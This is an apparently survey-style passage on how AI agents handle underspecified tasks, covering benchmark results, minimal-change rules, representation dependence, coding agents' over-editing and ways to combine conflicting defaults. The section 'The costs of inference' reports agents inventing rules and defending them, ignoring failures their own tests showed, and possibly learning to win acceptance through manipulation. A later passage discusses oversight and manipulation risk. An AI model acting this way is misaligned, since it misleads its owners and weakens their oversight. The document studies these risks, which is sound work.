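|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 23.4 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 39.1 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 28.1 | 31.3 | 78.1 |

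Across the eight strongest models, the evidence prompt raised the share of individual requirements met on the first try by 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points, but the success rate on whole tasks was still 53 to 67 points lower than with a full instruction. Making the agent write a plan first didn't raise the success rate for any of the three models tested this way.

Inference also contributed less after the first attempt. Depending on the model, 37.0% to 58.7% of the requirements behind a complaint passed on the next try, but agents resolved at most 17.6% of the remaining requirements before the owner complained about them. Research tasks were especially hard, probably because a bad choice of data range or control doesn't make a program crash. The agent has to find the right choice in the records.

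The results show that looking beyond the instruction helps when there is something to find. But the benchmark favours agents that infer requirements, because every missing requirement is discoverable by design. It also scores only the five requirements, so an agent that made unwanted changes elsewhere would lose no points unless those changes broke one of the five. Much of what the agents had to infer concerned payments, files and data. For this, an agent needs to know a little about the author, such as that owners dislike double charges, but it has to learn much more from the logs.

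### The costs of inference

An agent that infers a purpose can infer the wrong one and act on it confidently. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 failed attempts with the evidence prompt. In 25, the agent invented a rule in place of one the project documented, and defended it across submissions. In 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief despite records that contradicted it. In another 21, the agent's own test showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it.

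Fixed rules also give wrong results, but predictable ones. It is harder to plan around an assistant that archives for some people and deletes for others, depending on what it thinks they want.

Modelling an author also makes manipulation easier. An agent that can predict what the author wants can often predict what the author will accept, which may be different. The shop owner would probably have accepted the payment module and been happy with it until customers complained. An agent rewarded for acceptance could learn to produce work that looks right to that owner. In TiGanEval, persuading the simulated owner gained the agent nothing because a hidden program checked the requirements, but most real authors have no such program.

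Inferring the author's purpose also makes auditing harder, even without manipulation. A reviewer can check whether an agent followed a minimal-change rule by comparing the result with the original and looking for a smaller solution, but checking an inferred purpose requires knowing what the agent believed about the author and whether the evidence supported it. Inverse reward design at least produces explicit candidate rewards that people can inspect. A language-model agent may give only an explanation, which might not describe how it reached its decision.

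### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

Rohin Shah accepts that human models carry some of these risks but thinks that avoiding such models sacrifices too much. Commenting on Kumar and Garrabrant's post, Shah argued that a machine could in principle have any of an enormous number of goals, and that each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. "Prefer low impact" supplies only a few bits. If a machine relies on those bits alone, a rule strict enough to prevent every catastrophe will probably stop it from doing anything, and supplying more bits means telling it more about people.

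Shah also thought that Kumar and Garrabrant's independent audit was worth less than it seemed. The audit checks whether a machine's output fits human preferences. A machine is unlikely to pass without information about those preferences, and if it has enough information to pass, it already has a partial human model.

In a 2021 discussion of the question with Garrabrant, Shah argued that what a machine learns about people depends mainly on its task, since marketing requires much more knowledge about people than physics does. Garrabrant replied that oversight matters too. A physics system may learn little about people if they judge only its answers, but if they also judge its reasoning, it learns what kinds of reasoning they approve of. Shah agreed and suggested that judging the reasoning might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold, while admitting that the number was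 made up.

Shah expects oversight of a machine's reasoning to make the machine much safer, but a ban on human models would rule out much of that oversight. The machine would then have to discover how to reason by something like evolution, and people might not understand the result.

Garrabrant acknowledged that risk but replied that it is a different kind of risk from manipulation, so researchers should try to reduce both. Garrabrant added that far fewer people were working on systems without human models. In a written exchange, Garrabrant also argued that a boundary, such as a rule to think only about building better transistors, is enough if it keeps out the bad behaviour and allows enough useful behaviour, even if it also rules out some good behaviour.

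Shah doubted that this boundary would hold for machines far more intelligent than people. A machine seeking more resources would benefit from learning about the people around it, and could probably do so quickly. Garrabrant answered that machines without human models would only be a temporary measure. Neither thought they were likely to be enough to make the world safe, and Shah considered a plan based on human oversight more than 100 times as likely to work.

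Much of the disagreement is about how good oversight can become. Garrabrant's argument is most relevant to solvers that people can build without human data, such as theorem provers and synthesis tools. It is less relevant to language models, because a fixed rule does not remove what they already know about people.

### Comparing inference with fixed rules

The most useful evidence would come from testing fixed rules and inference on the same underspecified tasks. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) ran one such comparison in simple grid worlds. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* starts from the idea that a place where people have been living already reflects what they want. If Alice has been walking around a room full of vases and none is broken, she probably cares about vases.

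Their algorithm considers many possible rewards θ and asks how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its present state s₀ while pursuing each one:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

It looks for the reward that best explains the room, also taking a prior into account, and adds this to the reward that Alice wrote down. Shah and colleagues compared it with a literal agent, an agent penalized for any change in the features it observed, and an agent with the relative reachability penalty:

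| Task | Literal | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Do the same without breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Harvest apples with no instruction to do so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Keep the train running, as the reward specifies | Passes | Only with a low penalty | Only with a low penalty | Passes |
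| Keep the train running when the reward omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The agent penalized for change stepped on the train and broke it, because a broken train stays in one place. Both penalties also discouraged the agent from using a battery to keep the train running. The inferring agent saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running, and concluded that Alice wanted it to run. It also concluded that Alice disliked having batteries, which fit the evidence almost as well.

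The last task shows what a fixed rule can add. Alice's route never passed the distant vase, so the inferring agent learned nothing from finding it intact, and walked through it. Both penalties protected the vase without any evidence that Alice cared about it. The inferring agent failed partly because it knew exactly where Alice had started. If it had been unsure, it would have considered routes on which Alice might have broken the vase.

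Inference passed five of the six tests, while relative reachability clearly passed three, but this is only weak evidence in favour of inference. Shah and colleagues designed the tests to show the properties of their algorithm, gave it a correct model of how the world works, and chose the relevant features by hand. The apple test also assumes that an agent with no instructions should choose a task for itself, which many authors would not want.

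Nobody seems to have run a comparable test with language-model agents. Liu and colleagues compared inference with literal obedience, but not with an agent told to change as little as possible, avoid side effects or refuse ambiguous requests. They could easily add a minimal-change version to TiGanEval, since a single clause in the prompt reduced unnecessary edits in Zhu, Lim and Kan's experiments.

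A fair comparison would also need tasks where the evidence is misleading, and tasks like the one with the protected profiles, where an agent can finish the work by doing something the author would forbid. It would have to count unwanted changes as well as missed requirements. If agents using inference met more requirements on such tasks without causing more damage, that would be a strong reason to prefer inference to a fixed rule.

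## Whether the smallest change depends on how the world is described

An agent told to change as little as possible needs some way to tell which of two changes is smaller. It can only do this relative to a list of things that might have changed. Two lists can describe the same situation equally well, yet a different solution may be closest to that situation under each list. A rule has representation dependence if it selects a different solution when someone describes the same facts in different terms.

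### Two lamps

Suppose two lamps are off and the task is to turn on lamp 1. The specification doesn't mention lamp 2, so a solver can turn on lamp 1 alone or turn on both. It records the room as two yes-or-no facts and picks the solution that changes the fewest. Here are three facts it could choose from:

| | Lamp 1 on? | Lamp 2 on? | Lamps alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No | Yes |
| Only lamp 1 on | Yes | No | No |
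| Both lamps on | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the solver records whether each lamp is on, turning on lamp 1 alone changes one fact and turning on both changes two, so it leaves lamp 2 off. If it instead records whether lamp 1 is on and whether the two lamps are in the same state, turning on lamp 1 alone changes two facts and turning on both changes one, so it turns on both.

Both descriptions are complete, because the state of lamp 1 and whether the lamps are alike together determine the state of lamp 2. The example counts every fact equally, but its result doesn't depend on counting. In the first description, the changes needed for lamp 1 alone are a subset of those needed for both lamps, and in the second the reverse is true. A solver that only compared sets of changes, as circumscription does, would therefore also change its answer between the two descriptions.

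Software often stores facts in forms like "lamps alike", though that example may look contrived. A document can store a single type size for all its headings. If someone asks for a larger first heading, the smallest edit changes the shared number and enlarges every heading. If the document stores each size separately, the smallest edit enlarges only the first.

McCarthy noticed the problem in the 1979 draft on circumscription and compared the choice of basic terms to the choice of a co-ordinate system for physical space. Changing the basic terms leaves the models of a set of facts the same but can change which models are minimal. In McCarthy's simplest example, the language has one basic statement, p, and the solver knows nothing about it. Circumscription makes as few basic statements true as possible, so the solver concludes that p is false. If the basic statement instead means "not p",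 the solver concludes that p is true. The draft also starts an example with the same form as the lamps, in which one fact holds exactly when two others agree, but breaks off before finishing it.

McCarthy also mentions a world of blocks that one can describe with either "on" or "above". Suppose a robot has to get a block off the table, and can put it on a single block or on a stack of five. Either move puts the block on one other block, so a solver that counts "on" facts ranks the moves equally. A solver that counts "above" facts chooses the single block, because using the stack would put the block above five others.

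### Splitting states

Relative reachability avoids the lamp problem because it compares the states an agent can still reach, and renaming those states doesn't change how many there are. But the measure still depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states.

Suppose a room has ten possible states and a robot can do its task in two ways. One breaks a radio, which rules out the two states in which it is playing. The other jams a cupboard, which rules out three other states. The penalty is the share of states lost, so the robot chooses to break the radio.

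Now the designer also records which of three stations the radio is playing. Each of the two radio states becomes three, and the robot prefers to jam the cupboard:

| | Number of states | A: break the radio | B: jam the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without stations | 10 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| With stations | 14 | 6/14 ≈ 0.43 | 3/14 ≈ 0.21 |

This calculation makes four assumptions:

- The robot could have reached every state if it had done nothing, including all three versions of each radio state.
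- Each option makes its own states completely unreachable and leaves the others as easy to reach as before, with no discounting for longer routes.
- Every state has the same weight.
- The new detail applies only to the states in which the radio is playing.

More generally, suppose A rules out a states, each of which the designer splits into m, and B rules out b states that the designer doesn't split. A gets the larger penalty whenever a × m > b. Two stations would have been enough here, giving A a penalty of 4/12 and B a penalty of 3/12.

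The split also lowers the penalty for jamming the cupboard, although nothing about the cupboard has changed. If the penalty weight β is 10 and the task earns 2.5 points, the penalty for jamming it was 3 points before the split, so the robot wouldn't do it. The penalty is now about 2.1 points, so the robot jams the cupboard.

A detail that splits every state equally doesn't change the penalties. If each of the ten states were split into three, the penalties would be 6/30 and 9/30, the same as before. The designer could also give each station a third of the old state's weight, but that means treating the old division as the correct one.

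The same thing happens when people spread probabilities evenly over possibilities. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller study maximum entropy, a method that keeps probabilities as even as the known facts allow. Suppose nothing is known about an object. If the only available term is "colourful", the method gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colourful. If the terms are instead "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means having at least one of these colours, the probability is 7/8.

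In another of their examples, the only information given to the method is that half of all birds fly. With the terms "bird" and "fly", it gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird. With "bird" and "flying bird", the probability is 2/3. Only the first vocabulary splits the things that aren't birds into those that fly and those that don't. The second treats them as a single case, as the first version of the room did with the radio states.

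### The price of language independence

Belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it, has two standard measures of the size of a change. The 2015 paper *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* defines both. The Hamming distance, which the solver used to compare the lamps, is the number of basic facts on which two states differ. The drastic distance is 0 if the states are identical and 1 otherwise.

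In *Lost in Translation*, Marquis and Schwind call a method language independent if it gives the same results after someone translates its basic symbols into others. They found that a method can satisfy the usual conditions for rational belief revision and still lack even the most basic useful form of this independence. Methods based on the Hamming distance have the basic form, but they withstand fewer kinds of translation than methods based on the drastic distance. In the journal version (2014), Marquis and Schwind also examined belief update, where the world itself has changed, and found that the usual conditions for update don't guarantee this independence either.

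The Hamming distance stays the same under simple translations, such as swapping the names of the lamps or recording "off" instead of "on", because they don't affect how many facts change. The distance changes only when a new basic fact combines several old ones, as "lamps alike" does.

The drastic distance stays the same under any translation that keeps different states distinct, but it is far too crude for a default rule. It counts both solutions to the lamp task as equally large changes. When new information contradicts old beliefs, revision based on this distance keeps the new information and drops everything else. A program repair tool that used it would score a completely rewritten program as no further from the original than one with a single corrected character.

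No finer measure can be independent of how the states are labelled. If a and b are different states, and so are c and d, some relabelling moves a to c and b to d. A measure that doesn't depend on labels must therefore give both pairs the same distance. Every pair of different states is then equally far apart, so the measure is the drastic distance, apart from a change of scale.

Halpern and Koller proved a similar result about probabilities. A method that ignores irrelevant information and gives the same answers in every vocabulary can conclude little more than what follows logically from the facts. They also showed that such a method can't assume by default that two unrelated facts are independent. Likewise, a fully language-independent solver for the lamp task could conclude only that lamp 1 should be on.

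### Facts and laws

Some cases that seem to depend on wording are really about missing information. Compare these two sets of beliefs:

1. The switch is on. The lamp is lit.
2. The switch is on. If the switch is on, the lamp is lit.

The two sets are equivalent in ordinary logic. But if someone then learns that the lamp isn't lit, it is reasonable with the first set to keep believing that the switch is on, while with the second it seems better to conclude that the switch is off. Revision based on the Hamming distance keeps the switch on in both cases, because it treats equivalent sets alike.

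Researchers have long disagreed about whether revision should be sensitive to syntax, treating equivalent sets differently because of how they are written. In *Minimal Change in Modal Logic S5*, Aguilera-Ventura, Ben-Naim and Herzig (2025) suggest avoiding the dispute by writing the "if" sentence as a law that holds in every possible situation, instead of a claim that happens to be true now. The two sets are then no longer equivalent, and under their method only the second case yields the conclusion that the switch is off.

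This helps with the lamps if one switch controls both. The lamps must then be alike, so turning on lamp 1 also turns on lamp 2, whichever facts the solver records. If the lamps just happen to be alike, no law links them. Both solutions are still possible, and which one the solver picks still depends on the facts it records.

The method also depends on which facts are on the list. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues tried three ways of measuring the distance between sets of possible situations, and only one met all three of their conditions for minimal change. That measure adds up the distance from each situation to the nearest one in the other set, so it favours worlds with fewer possible situations. Suppose a solver using this measure believes that the heating can never be on, and then learns that it must always be on. If the heating is the only fact on its list, the solver concludes nothing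 else. If the list also includes whether a window is open, the solver concludes that the window is either always open or never open, although it has learned nothing about the window. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues note that their method therefore breaks a principle that unrelated beliefs should survive a revision.

### Small edits and small changes in behaviour

Program repair has two main ways to measure the size of a patch. Syntactic distance compares the text of two programs, often by counting edits to the syntax tree, which shows how a program's expressions and statements fit together. Semantic distance compares what the programs do when they run, such as which statements they execute or what values their variables take.

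The two can differ even for a very short program. *Program Repair via Direct State Manipulation* (Hu, Evavold and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student's function that should find the gap between the largest and smallest numbers in a list. For the list 9, 5, 4 it returns 1 instead of 5, because its loop skips the first number. The correct repair starts the loop at 0 rather than 1. Given only this test, the repair tool Qlose changes "max - min" to "max - min + 4", which passes the test but gives the wrong answer for most other lists.

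The correct repair changes one number in the syntax tree, while the wrong one adds an operator and a number, so the correct repair is closer to the original by syntactic distance. But the wrong repair is closer if we compare the values of the variables, because it leaves them all unchanged until the final subtraction, whereas the correct one adds a pass through the loop and raises "max" from 5 to 9. Qlose needed two more tests to find the correct repair.

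Semantic distance does better with another patch, an example from *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018). A method for drawing charts crashes when it has no data, so a repair tool adds one line that makes the method stop immediately. The tests check only for crashes, so they pass. The patch barely changes the program's text, but the program no longer draws anything.

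Xiong and colleagues tested both kinds of distance on 139 patches that passed their tests, 29 of which were correct. A limit on syntactic distance that rejected 56.3% of the incorrect patches also rejected at least 66.7% of the correct ones, which is worse than rejecting patches at random. With semantic distance, a limit that rejected the same share of incorrect patches also rejected 43.3% of the correct ones. The researchers note that either distance might still rank the correct patch first for a particular bug.

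Their own filter rejected the same share of incorrect patches without rejecting any correct ones. It also compares the statements a program executes, but its criterion is that they should stay much the same on tests that passed before and change on tests that failed. This suggests that which tests a patch affects is more informative than how much it changes the program's behaviour overall.

Even this filter depends on how it describes behaviour. Xiong and colleagues also tried it on 194 correct patches by human developers, and it wrongly rejected 16. In ten of those, the patched program behaved almost the same as before on the tests that had already passed, but it executed different statements, for instance by calling another method that did the same job.

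### Three kinds of minimal patch

In November 2026, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, distinguished three things that "minimal patch" can mean:

| Kind | Meaning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | No patch that passes the check has fewer separate edits | The search is infeasible in a large project |
| 1-minimal | Removing any single edit makes the patch fail the check | The result depends on the check and on what counts as one edit |
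| Semantic minimum | No patch that meets the specification changes the program's meaning less | Good specifications are rare |

A patch can be 1-minimal without being small. If one edit doubles a number and another halves it, removing either alone breaks the program, but both could be removed safely. An agent that replaces an entire function in one edit may also produce a 1-minimal patch.

Goel and colleagues measured how close patches come to being 1-minimal, because they could test this directly. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as necessary if the tests failed without it.

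In one of their illustrations, an agent fixes a date function that crashes on empty text. Its patch has four blocks: the fix, an extra type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. Only the fix is necessary, so the patch scores 1/4. If the four edits had been next to each other, the method would have merged them into one necessary block and the patch would have scored 1. Splitting states caused the same problem for relative reachability. The problem probably matters less in practice here, since the ranking of models stayed the same when the researchers weighted blocks by length.

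They applied the method to 7,660 successful patches from 18 models. Most were for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, and the rest were for DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five programming languages. Whether the agents wrote bloated patches, as they are often said to, depends on what counts as part of the change. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. The ratio was 1.09 without test files and 0.86 for code alone.

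Tests made up 61% of the edits beyond the necessary code, and documentation made up 13%. Many authors would welcome the tests. When the researchers planted artificial bugs, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. On DeepSWE, 58% of the extra edits were code.

Whether agents write more unnecessary code than developers also depends on the definition. These are the average shares of code blocks that were necessary on SWE-bench Verified:

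| A block is necessary if, without it, ... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| the task's tests fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| the tests fail, or the program loses behaviour that the developer's patch also has | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| the tests fail, or the program behaves differently in any way the researchers detected | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Agents do better than developers under the first and third definitions and worse under the second. The second definition favours developers because it uses their patches as the standard, so any block of theirs that affects behaviour counts as necessary. The first leaves out behaviour that the tests don't cover, and the third counts every change in behaviour as wanted.

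Some findings matter whichever definition a designer prefers. Judged by the tests, about 11% of the agents' code blocks were unnecessary, but 89% of the unnecessary blocks that the researchers examined changed what the program did. Removing leftover debugging code would hardly help, because agents wrote 83% of the unnecessary blocks while making the fix and only about 4% while debugging. Models also differed a lot, with Claude Sonnet 5 leaving 0.34 unnecessary blocks per task and Gemini 3.7 Flash leaving 1.23, although they solved about the same share of the tasks. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unnecessary code.

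Goel and colleagues also tried applying the rule automatically. An agent can't see the hidden tests for its task, so they removed every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests. This eliminated 67.3% of the code that was unnecessary under the second definition, but more than half of the blocks removed were necessary, and about 11% of the patches stopped working. When the researchers asked models to justify each block and drop any they couldn't justify, the models found 35.5% of the unnecessary code and broke 1.8% of the patches.

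### Using a natural vocabulary

An obvious reply is that "lamp 2 is on" is a natural description and "the lamps are alike" is not. Philosophers have discussed this reply in connection with truthlikeness, the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. The entry on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by David Miller. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Call it "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or neither. The new terms reverse the order of three false forecasts:

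| Forecast | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | Errors about hot, minnesotan, arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

Logic alone can't show that "rainy" is the better term, because someone who grew up with "minnesotan" could define "rainy" as both hot and minnesotan, or neither.

Some philosophers answer that certain terms match real divisions in the world. David Armstrong thought that finding out which terms do so was a job for developed science. But the basic terms of physics would be a poor choice for a default rule, because opening a window disturbs far more particles than deleting a database does.

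Another answer is that the two vocabularies describe different possibilities, because a possibility's identity depends partly on how close it is to others. This removes the contradiction but makes the vocabularies impossible to compare. Two robots using different vocabularies could turn on different lamps and both be right that they had made the smallest change.

A more practical version for machines is to record things that someone can change separately. If each lamp has its own switch, "lamp 2 is on" qualifies and "the lamps are alike" doesn't, since nobody can change whether the lamps are alike without changing a lamp. This requires knowledge of causes, as the repairs to the Yale shooting problem did. What qualifies also depends on the available tools, since an agent with a single command that sets every lamp to match lamp 1 can make them alike in one step.

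Machines mostly use vocabularies that people made for other reasons. A grid world's designer lists its states, a programming language determines the syntax tree, and a company's staff choose the fields in its database. A language model learns its categories from text. These vocabularies often work well because people made them for similar jobs, but they can leave out what matters, such as which backup holds the only copy of a company's passwords.

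### Averaging over vocabularies

Instead of choosing one vocabulary, a designer could average the distances from several. Apart from the order of the facts and swapping yes with no, there are three complete ways to describe two lamps with two yes-or-no facts:

| Facts recorded | Changes for lamp 1 alone | Changes for both lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp 1, lamp 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lamp 1, lamps alike | 2 | 1 |
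| Lamp 2, lamps alike | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 4/3 | 4/3 |

When a designer averages equally over every possible description, every two distinct states end up the same distance apart, which is the drastic distance again.

Unequal weights avoid the tie. The encyclopedia suggests weighting each set of terms by the probability that it reflects the real divisions in the world. If the first description of the lamps has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, turning on lamp 1 alone scores 1.4 and turning on both scores 1.6. But the answer now depends on the weights, and the designer needs a basis for choosing them. In the radio example, the robot jams the cupboard if the two descriptions have equal weights. It breaks the radio only if the description without stations has more than about 68% of the weight.

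Averaging may still be useful when a designer has a few reasonable descriptions and no strong preference between them. It will usually rule out a solution whose change looks tiny in one description but enormous in the others.

### Accepting only stable choices

A more cautious solver could act only when every description leads to the same choice, and otherwise refuse. This is like refusing a task when different readings of it lead to different solutions. If the designer allows every possible description, the solver will refuse almost everything, including the lamp task.

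As a compromise, Halpern and Koller recommend requiring the same answer only across a limited class of descriptions. For example, a designer might let someone replace "colourful" with "red, blue or green" but not replace "red" with "sparrow". They show how to build methods that meet this weaker requirement and can still assume that unrelated facts are independent. But the designer has to choose the class, and a larger class means more refusals.

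Some comparisons don't need such a choice. If one option rules out everything that another does, and something more, it has the larger reachability penalty however finely the designer divides the states. This holds under the same assumptions as the radio example, except that the states can have any positive weights. An agent tidying a folder can therefore conclude that deleting two junk files is better than deleting those files and the only copy of the company's passwords. But if it must choose between deleting a junk file and deleting the passwords, neither loss includes the other, so the agent has to refuse.

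## What to do when the default rules disagree

Even when everyone agrees on how to describe the world, two default rules can choose different solutions to the same task. Suppose the job that produces a company's nightly sales report isn't allowed to read a file it needs. The author asks an agent to let the job read the file, and the agent finds two ways to do it:

- Option 1 edits one line of a shared setting. The line governs four user accounts, including the job's, and ten files, so the edit changes access for 40 user-file pairs.
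- Option 2 adds six lines that make an exception for this job and this file. It changes access for one pair.

The job's name is also ambiguous, because the company has one job called "nightly-report" on a test system and another on its live system. Each system has its own settings, and neither job can read its copy of the file.

| Rule | What it considers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | 1 line or 6 lines | Option 1 |
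| Fewest side effects | 39 unneeded changes in access or none | Option 2 |
| Weakest solution | How little the solution commits to | "Any policy that lets the job read the file" |
| Refusal | The name fits two jobs | Nothing |

The weakest answer permits both options, but also a policy that lets everyone read everything. This answer describes a set of policies, and the agent can install only one of them.

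Real administrators face similar choices. In *Multiview*, Shen, Shan and Zhou describe a volunteer who needs to read one year's applications on a web server. The safer fix is to add a new block of settings for that year's folder. Opening the folder that holds every year's applications is easier, because that folder already has a block. They also cite a study of real access problems in which 38.1% of cases ended with a new security mistake. For one problem they found online, the most popular answer was to turn off the server's access control completely.

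### Which conflicts are deep?

Short edits conflict with narrow effects in shared settings, which exist so that one edit can change access for many people. The UnderSpecBench results suggest that shared systems are also where agents most often go too far. A designer could remove the conflict by counting changed permissions instead of changed lines. The minimal-change rule would then choose option 2 as well, but it would be the same as the side-effect rule. No rule would protect the settings themselves, and after a hundred such requests they would contain 600 lines of exceptions that few people would want to review.

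Permissive solutions that allow harm mostly result from a loose definition. "Leave as much open as possible" is ambiguous about whose choices to keep open. Letting everyone read everything leaves the most open to users, while Option 2 leaves the most open to the administrator, who can still decide about the other 39 pairs. If the designer specifies that the administrator's choices should stay open, the weakest-solution rule and the side-effect rule agree here.

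Shen and colleagues use an ordering that makes this precise. If R(c) is the set of all accesses that configuration c allows, then c₁ is at least as secure as c₂ when

R(c₁) ⊆ R(c₂).

Option 1 allows every pair that option 2 allows, plus 39 more, so option 2 is more secure no matter how you count or weight the pairs.

Refusing to choose conflicts with the other rules whenever waiting does harm. Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, give the example of a hungry donkey that can eat a nearby bale of hay or a more distant bucket of apples. It prefers nearby food, but it also prefers apples to hay. If it refuses to choose, it starves, which is worse than either meal. But they don't think choosing is always right. A parent who finds two children fighting, each blaming the other, has no good reason to believe one over the other.

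No definition removes this conflict, though the agent can sometimes avoid it. It could avoid refusing by giving both jobs access, which would satisfy the author whichever job they meant. But the edit would be longer, at twelve lines, and would give one job access that nobody asked for.

### A strict priority order

The simplest way to combine the rules is to rank them and let a lower rule decide only when the ones above it are tied. This is called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words in the same way. If refusal comes first, the agent does nothing. If the author has already said which job is meant, the order of the other rules decides:

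- With fewest edits first, the agent chooses option 1.
- With fewest side effects first, it chooses option 2.

Under a strict order, the size of a difference doesn't matter. If edits come first, the agent would choose option 1 even if that option changed 40,000 pairs. If side effects come first, it would write 6,000 lines to avoid changing one unneeded pair. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes the same property in planning under uncertainty. An agent that treats one outcome as infinitely bad must prefer any completely safe plan to any plan with the slightest chance of that outcome, whatever else the plans offer. Real plans rarely carry exactly equal risks, so the lower priorities would hardly ever matter.

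Designers often soften the order with slack, which lets the agent do slightly worse on a higher priority if that improves a lower one. With edits first, the agent would choose option 2 if the slack were five lines, but option 1 if it were four. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) reports a similar effect with a robot in a real home. Without slack, the robot favoured its main objective, monitoring, over avoiding a certain region, but with slack it steered away from that region on the way to its goal.

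Slack can also make an agent give something up for no benefit. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a maze in which two moves are equally good for the lower-priority objective, but slack lets the agent take the one that is worse for the higher-priority objective. The researchers tried to fix this by giving the lower-priority objective a threshold too, but the two thresholds then interacted in ways that were hard to predict.

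The designer can also turn one rule into a limit. Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan (2023), in *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud*, tighten a policy until it meets a bound on how much it permits, while still allowing a given set of requests. In the sales example, a limit of ten changed pairs would rule out option 1, while a limit of 50 would allow both options, and the shorter edit would be chosen. The designer has to choose the limit, as with slack.

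A priority order can work well when the designer chooses it for a particular job. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, built a tool that tightens access policies on Amazon's cloud service. In their example, an instructor gives teaching assistants broad access during a trial run and then wants to remove what they don't need. The tool proceeds as follows:

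1. It considers only policies with the same structure as the instructor's, in which certain values, such as folder names, may differ.
2. It keeps those that allow every request in the access log and nothing that the old policy refused.
3. It chooses the least permissive one that remains.

At first, the assistants could write anywhere in the class's storage. The new policy lets them upload only to the folder for graded work. In tests on real policies, the tool removed up to 99% of the permitted actions, and the new policies still allowed all the requests the researchers had withheld from the tool.

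The order of the steps matters. If the tool had searched for the least permissive policy before accounting for structure, the policy would have listed exactly the requests in the log. It would be unreadable and would block the next student whose file had a new name. Staying close to the old text therefore also keeps the tool from removing too much access.

But the tool can only remove access, so it could not have helped with the sales report. It also needs a log of what people did during the trial run, which is good evidence of what the instructor wants to let them do.

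### A weighted sum

A weighted sum takes the size of each difference into account. Let L be the number of lines edited, P the number of user-file pairs whose access changes, and λ the cost of changing one pair, measured in lines. The agent picks the option with the lowest value of

L + λP.

Option 1 costs 1 + 40λ and option 2 costs 6 + λ, so the agent chooses option 2 if λ is above 5/39, or about 0.13. The choice also depends on the units:

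| What the agent counts | λ | Option 1 | Option 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1 | 41 | 7 | Option 2 |
| Pairs | 0.1 | 5 | 6.1 | Option 1 |
| Users whose access changes | 1 | 5 | 7 | Option 1 |

Program repair has the same problem when it combines the size of an edit with the change in a program's behaviour. The repair tool built by Hu and colleagues calculates both and passes them to a separate function that combines them into one score. A designer can replace this function without changing the rest of the tool, which makes it easy to try different combinations but doesn't show which is best.

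A designer might try to avoid choosing λ by dividing each measure by its largest value among the available options. Option 1 then has a penalty of 1/6 + 40/40, or about 1.17, and option 2 has a penalty of 6/6 + 1/40, or about 1.03, so the agent chooses option 2. If the agent then finds option 3, a single line that turns off access control and changes 4,000 pairs, the penalty for option 1 falls to about 0.18, because its 40 pairs are now divided by 4,000 instead of 40. The penalty for option 2 is still about 1, so the agent switches to option 1. Option 3 reverses the agent's choice between the other two, even though the agent would never choose option 3 itself.

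In any weighted sum, a large enough penalty for one thing can also outweigh the penalty for another. If a longer edit adds a larger penalty than the extra access it would prevent, the agent makes the shorter edit, even if the extra access exposes the company's payroll.

### Acting only where the rules agree

The agent could instead prefer one solution to another only if no rule ranks the other higher. In the sales example, the rules about edits and side effects rank options 1 and 2 in opposite orders, so the agent can't choose between them. But it can discard option 3, which is as short as option 1 but changes far more access.

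This approach can't finish many tasks, but it can still produce a useful shortlist. Multiview, a tool built by Shen and colleagues, makes one for access problems. It tries many changes to the settings and discards any change that allows everything another change allows and more. It can't compare giving a user a more powerful role with giving the user's present role more permissions, because each may allow something the other doesn't. So it reports both, with their effects on the rest of the system, and an administrator chooses.

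Only three of the 11 representative problems that Shen and colleagues describe were narrowed to a single fix. The others were left with between two and ten. So even one rule often fails to pick a single solution if it can compare two sets of permissions only when one contains the other.

The shortlist helped 20 professionals and graduate students working on five real problems. The share of insecure fixes fell from 44.0% without the tool's reports to 2.0% with them, and diagnosis took 62.0% less time on average. These results depend on having someone available to choose from the shortlist.

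### A different rule for each domain

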